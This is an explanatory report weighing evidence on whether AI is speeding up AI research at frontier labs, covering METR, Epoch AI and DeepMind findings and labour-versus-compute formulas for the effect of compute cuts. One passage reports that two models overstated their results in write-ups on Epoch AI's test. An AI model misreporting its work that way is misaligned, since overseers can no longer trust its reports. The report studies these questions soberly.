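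The acceleration could still have other causes. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was moving late to large-scale reinforcement learning, which would explain a steeper trend even if AI contributed little to the research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted well. If so, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than the headline figure.

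### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if only software has sped up, it must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

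Software progress in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the required speed-up in labour may have reached about tenfold by now. That is near the 12-fold speed-up Anthropic staff informally report. Staff impressions are weak evidence, though. In an early-2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them by about 20%.

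Anthropic's code output suggests a smaller effect. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, starts from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, research output per person would rise by 8^0.5, or 2.8-fold. This estimate hardly changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work, but it falls to around twofold if AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same purpose. Putting 2.8 into Greenblatt's formula gives a 1.8-fold increase in the pace of research.

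METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two models more directly. People spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each using an AI model that METR assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single, easily measured engineering task, the kind of work where one would expect AI to help most.

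### Evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

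In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This may be compatible with the steady index. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. The situation may also have changed since October. Without a new measurement, though, the interview is weaker evidence than the index.

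*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

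Fable 5 did badly on Epoch AI's test and well in METR's pilot. The pilot gave people a goal and a clear way to measure success, while Epoch AI's test required a model to find a promising idea by itself. Anthropic had similarly said in April that its acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. AI can speed up research considerably by doing the engineering, but once coding takes little time, further gains have to come from the other parts of research.

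### Whether compute for experiments is the limit

Researchers with faster assistants still have to wait for experiments to finish. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) argues that a team can write code and prepare tests in hours instead of days, but testing the ideas takes cluster time, power and clean data. More labour would then produce a longer queue of untested ideas. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Barlark said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

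Davidson divides the feedback into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The dispute is about the second step. He argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled Anthropic's pace while compute growth has not accelerated. This rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck view, in which faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit later, and gains that appear only in larger training runs could have the same effect.

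METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

Tadepalli questions whether the extra labour alone caused the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but experiments use other R&D compute. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, the pace rises 1.8-fold if compute for experiments stays the same, and threefold if the company also triples that compute. On a logarithmic scale, AI then accounts for 55% of the threefold increase and compute for 45%. If METR's estimate of 80% is split the same way, AI accounts for 44% of the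 acceleration and R&D compute for 36%.

The argument depends on extra compute being available at a constant cost. Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from serving customers and from training runs. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less compute, and more of the progress will be due to AI. By Tadepalli's calculation, reaching METR's 80% would require the cost of additional compute to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He infers what a sensible company would have done, which may differ from what Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute. A record of experiment compute over time would allow a direct test of his argument.

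If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's evidence against bottlenecks is weaker, because labour and compute rose together. Software could also improve two to three times as fast without researchers becoming ten times as fast, if labour and experiment compute each sped up two- to threefold.

### What each view implies for a spending cut

In Greenblatt's formula, tenfold labour always makes research 3.5 times as fast, however little compute each researcher has. A simple alternative for the case where compute binds is

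research pace = 1/(0.55/L + 0.45/C)

L is labour and C is compute for experiments, both measured relative to a starting level of 1. Ten times the labour now only doubles the pace, and even unlimited labour can't raise it above 2.2 times its starting level. The numbers are invented, but they show why the present evidence doesn't settle the dispute. A company that had doubled its pace would look much the same under either formula, and the formulas would give clearly different results only if it tried to go much faster without more compute.

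The two formulas give different results for a cut in experiment compute.

| Assumption | Pace after halving compute | Time for the same work after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, any amount of labour | 73% | 2.8 times as long |
| Compute binds, labour at its old level | 69% | 5.1 times as long |
| Compute binds, ten times the labour | 53% | 9.0 times as long |

If compute is the bottleneck in research, a spending cut slows progress more as AI labour becomes more plentiful, because experiments are then the scarce input. A freeze in compute would also eventually stop AI labour from speeding up research. In this case, the better estimates of delay would come from models in which software progress depends on compute. Those models predict long delays, which a company could not avoid by running more agents.

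If labour can go on replacing compute, the same cut in compute slows research less. Research could even speed up again after a freeze through feedback, as each better model does more with the chips the company already has. A rule that limits compute would then need to start early or cut deeply to cause much delay. Tadepalli's result supports such a rule, since a limit on R&D compute would have prevented part of the acceleration he attributes to that compute.

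Under both views, the effect of a cut depends on what the company cuts. If it cuts only experiments, its AI researchers keep working and can choose the remaining experiments more carefully. If it also cuts the AI researchers, it loses labour and compute together, and under both formulas a 50% cut halves the pace.
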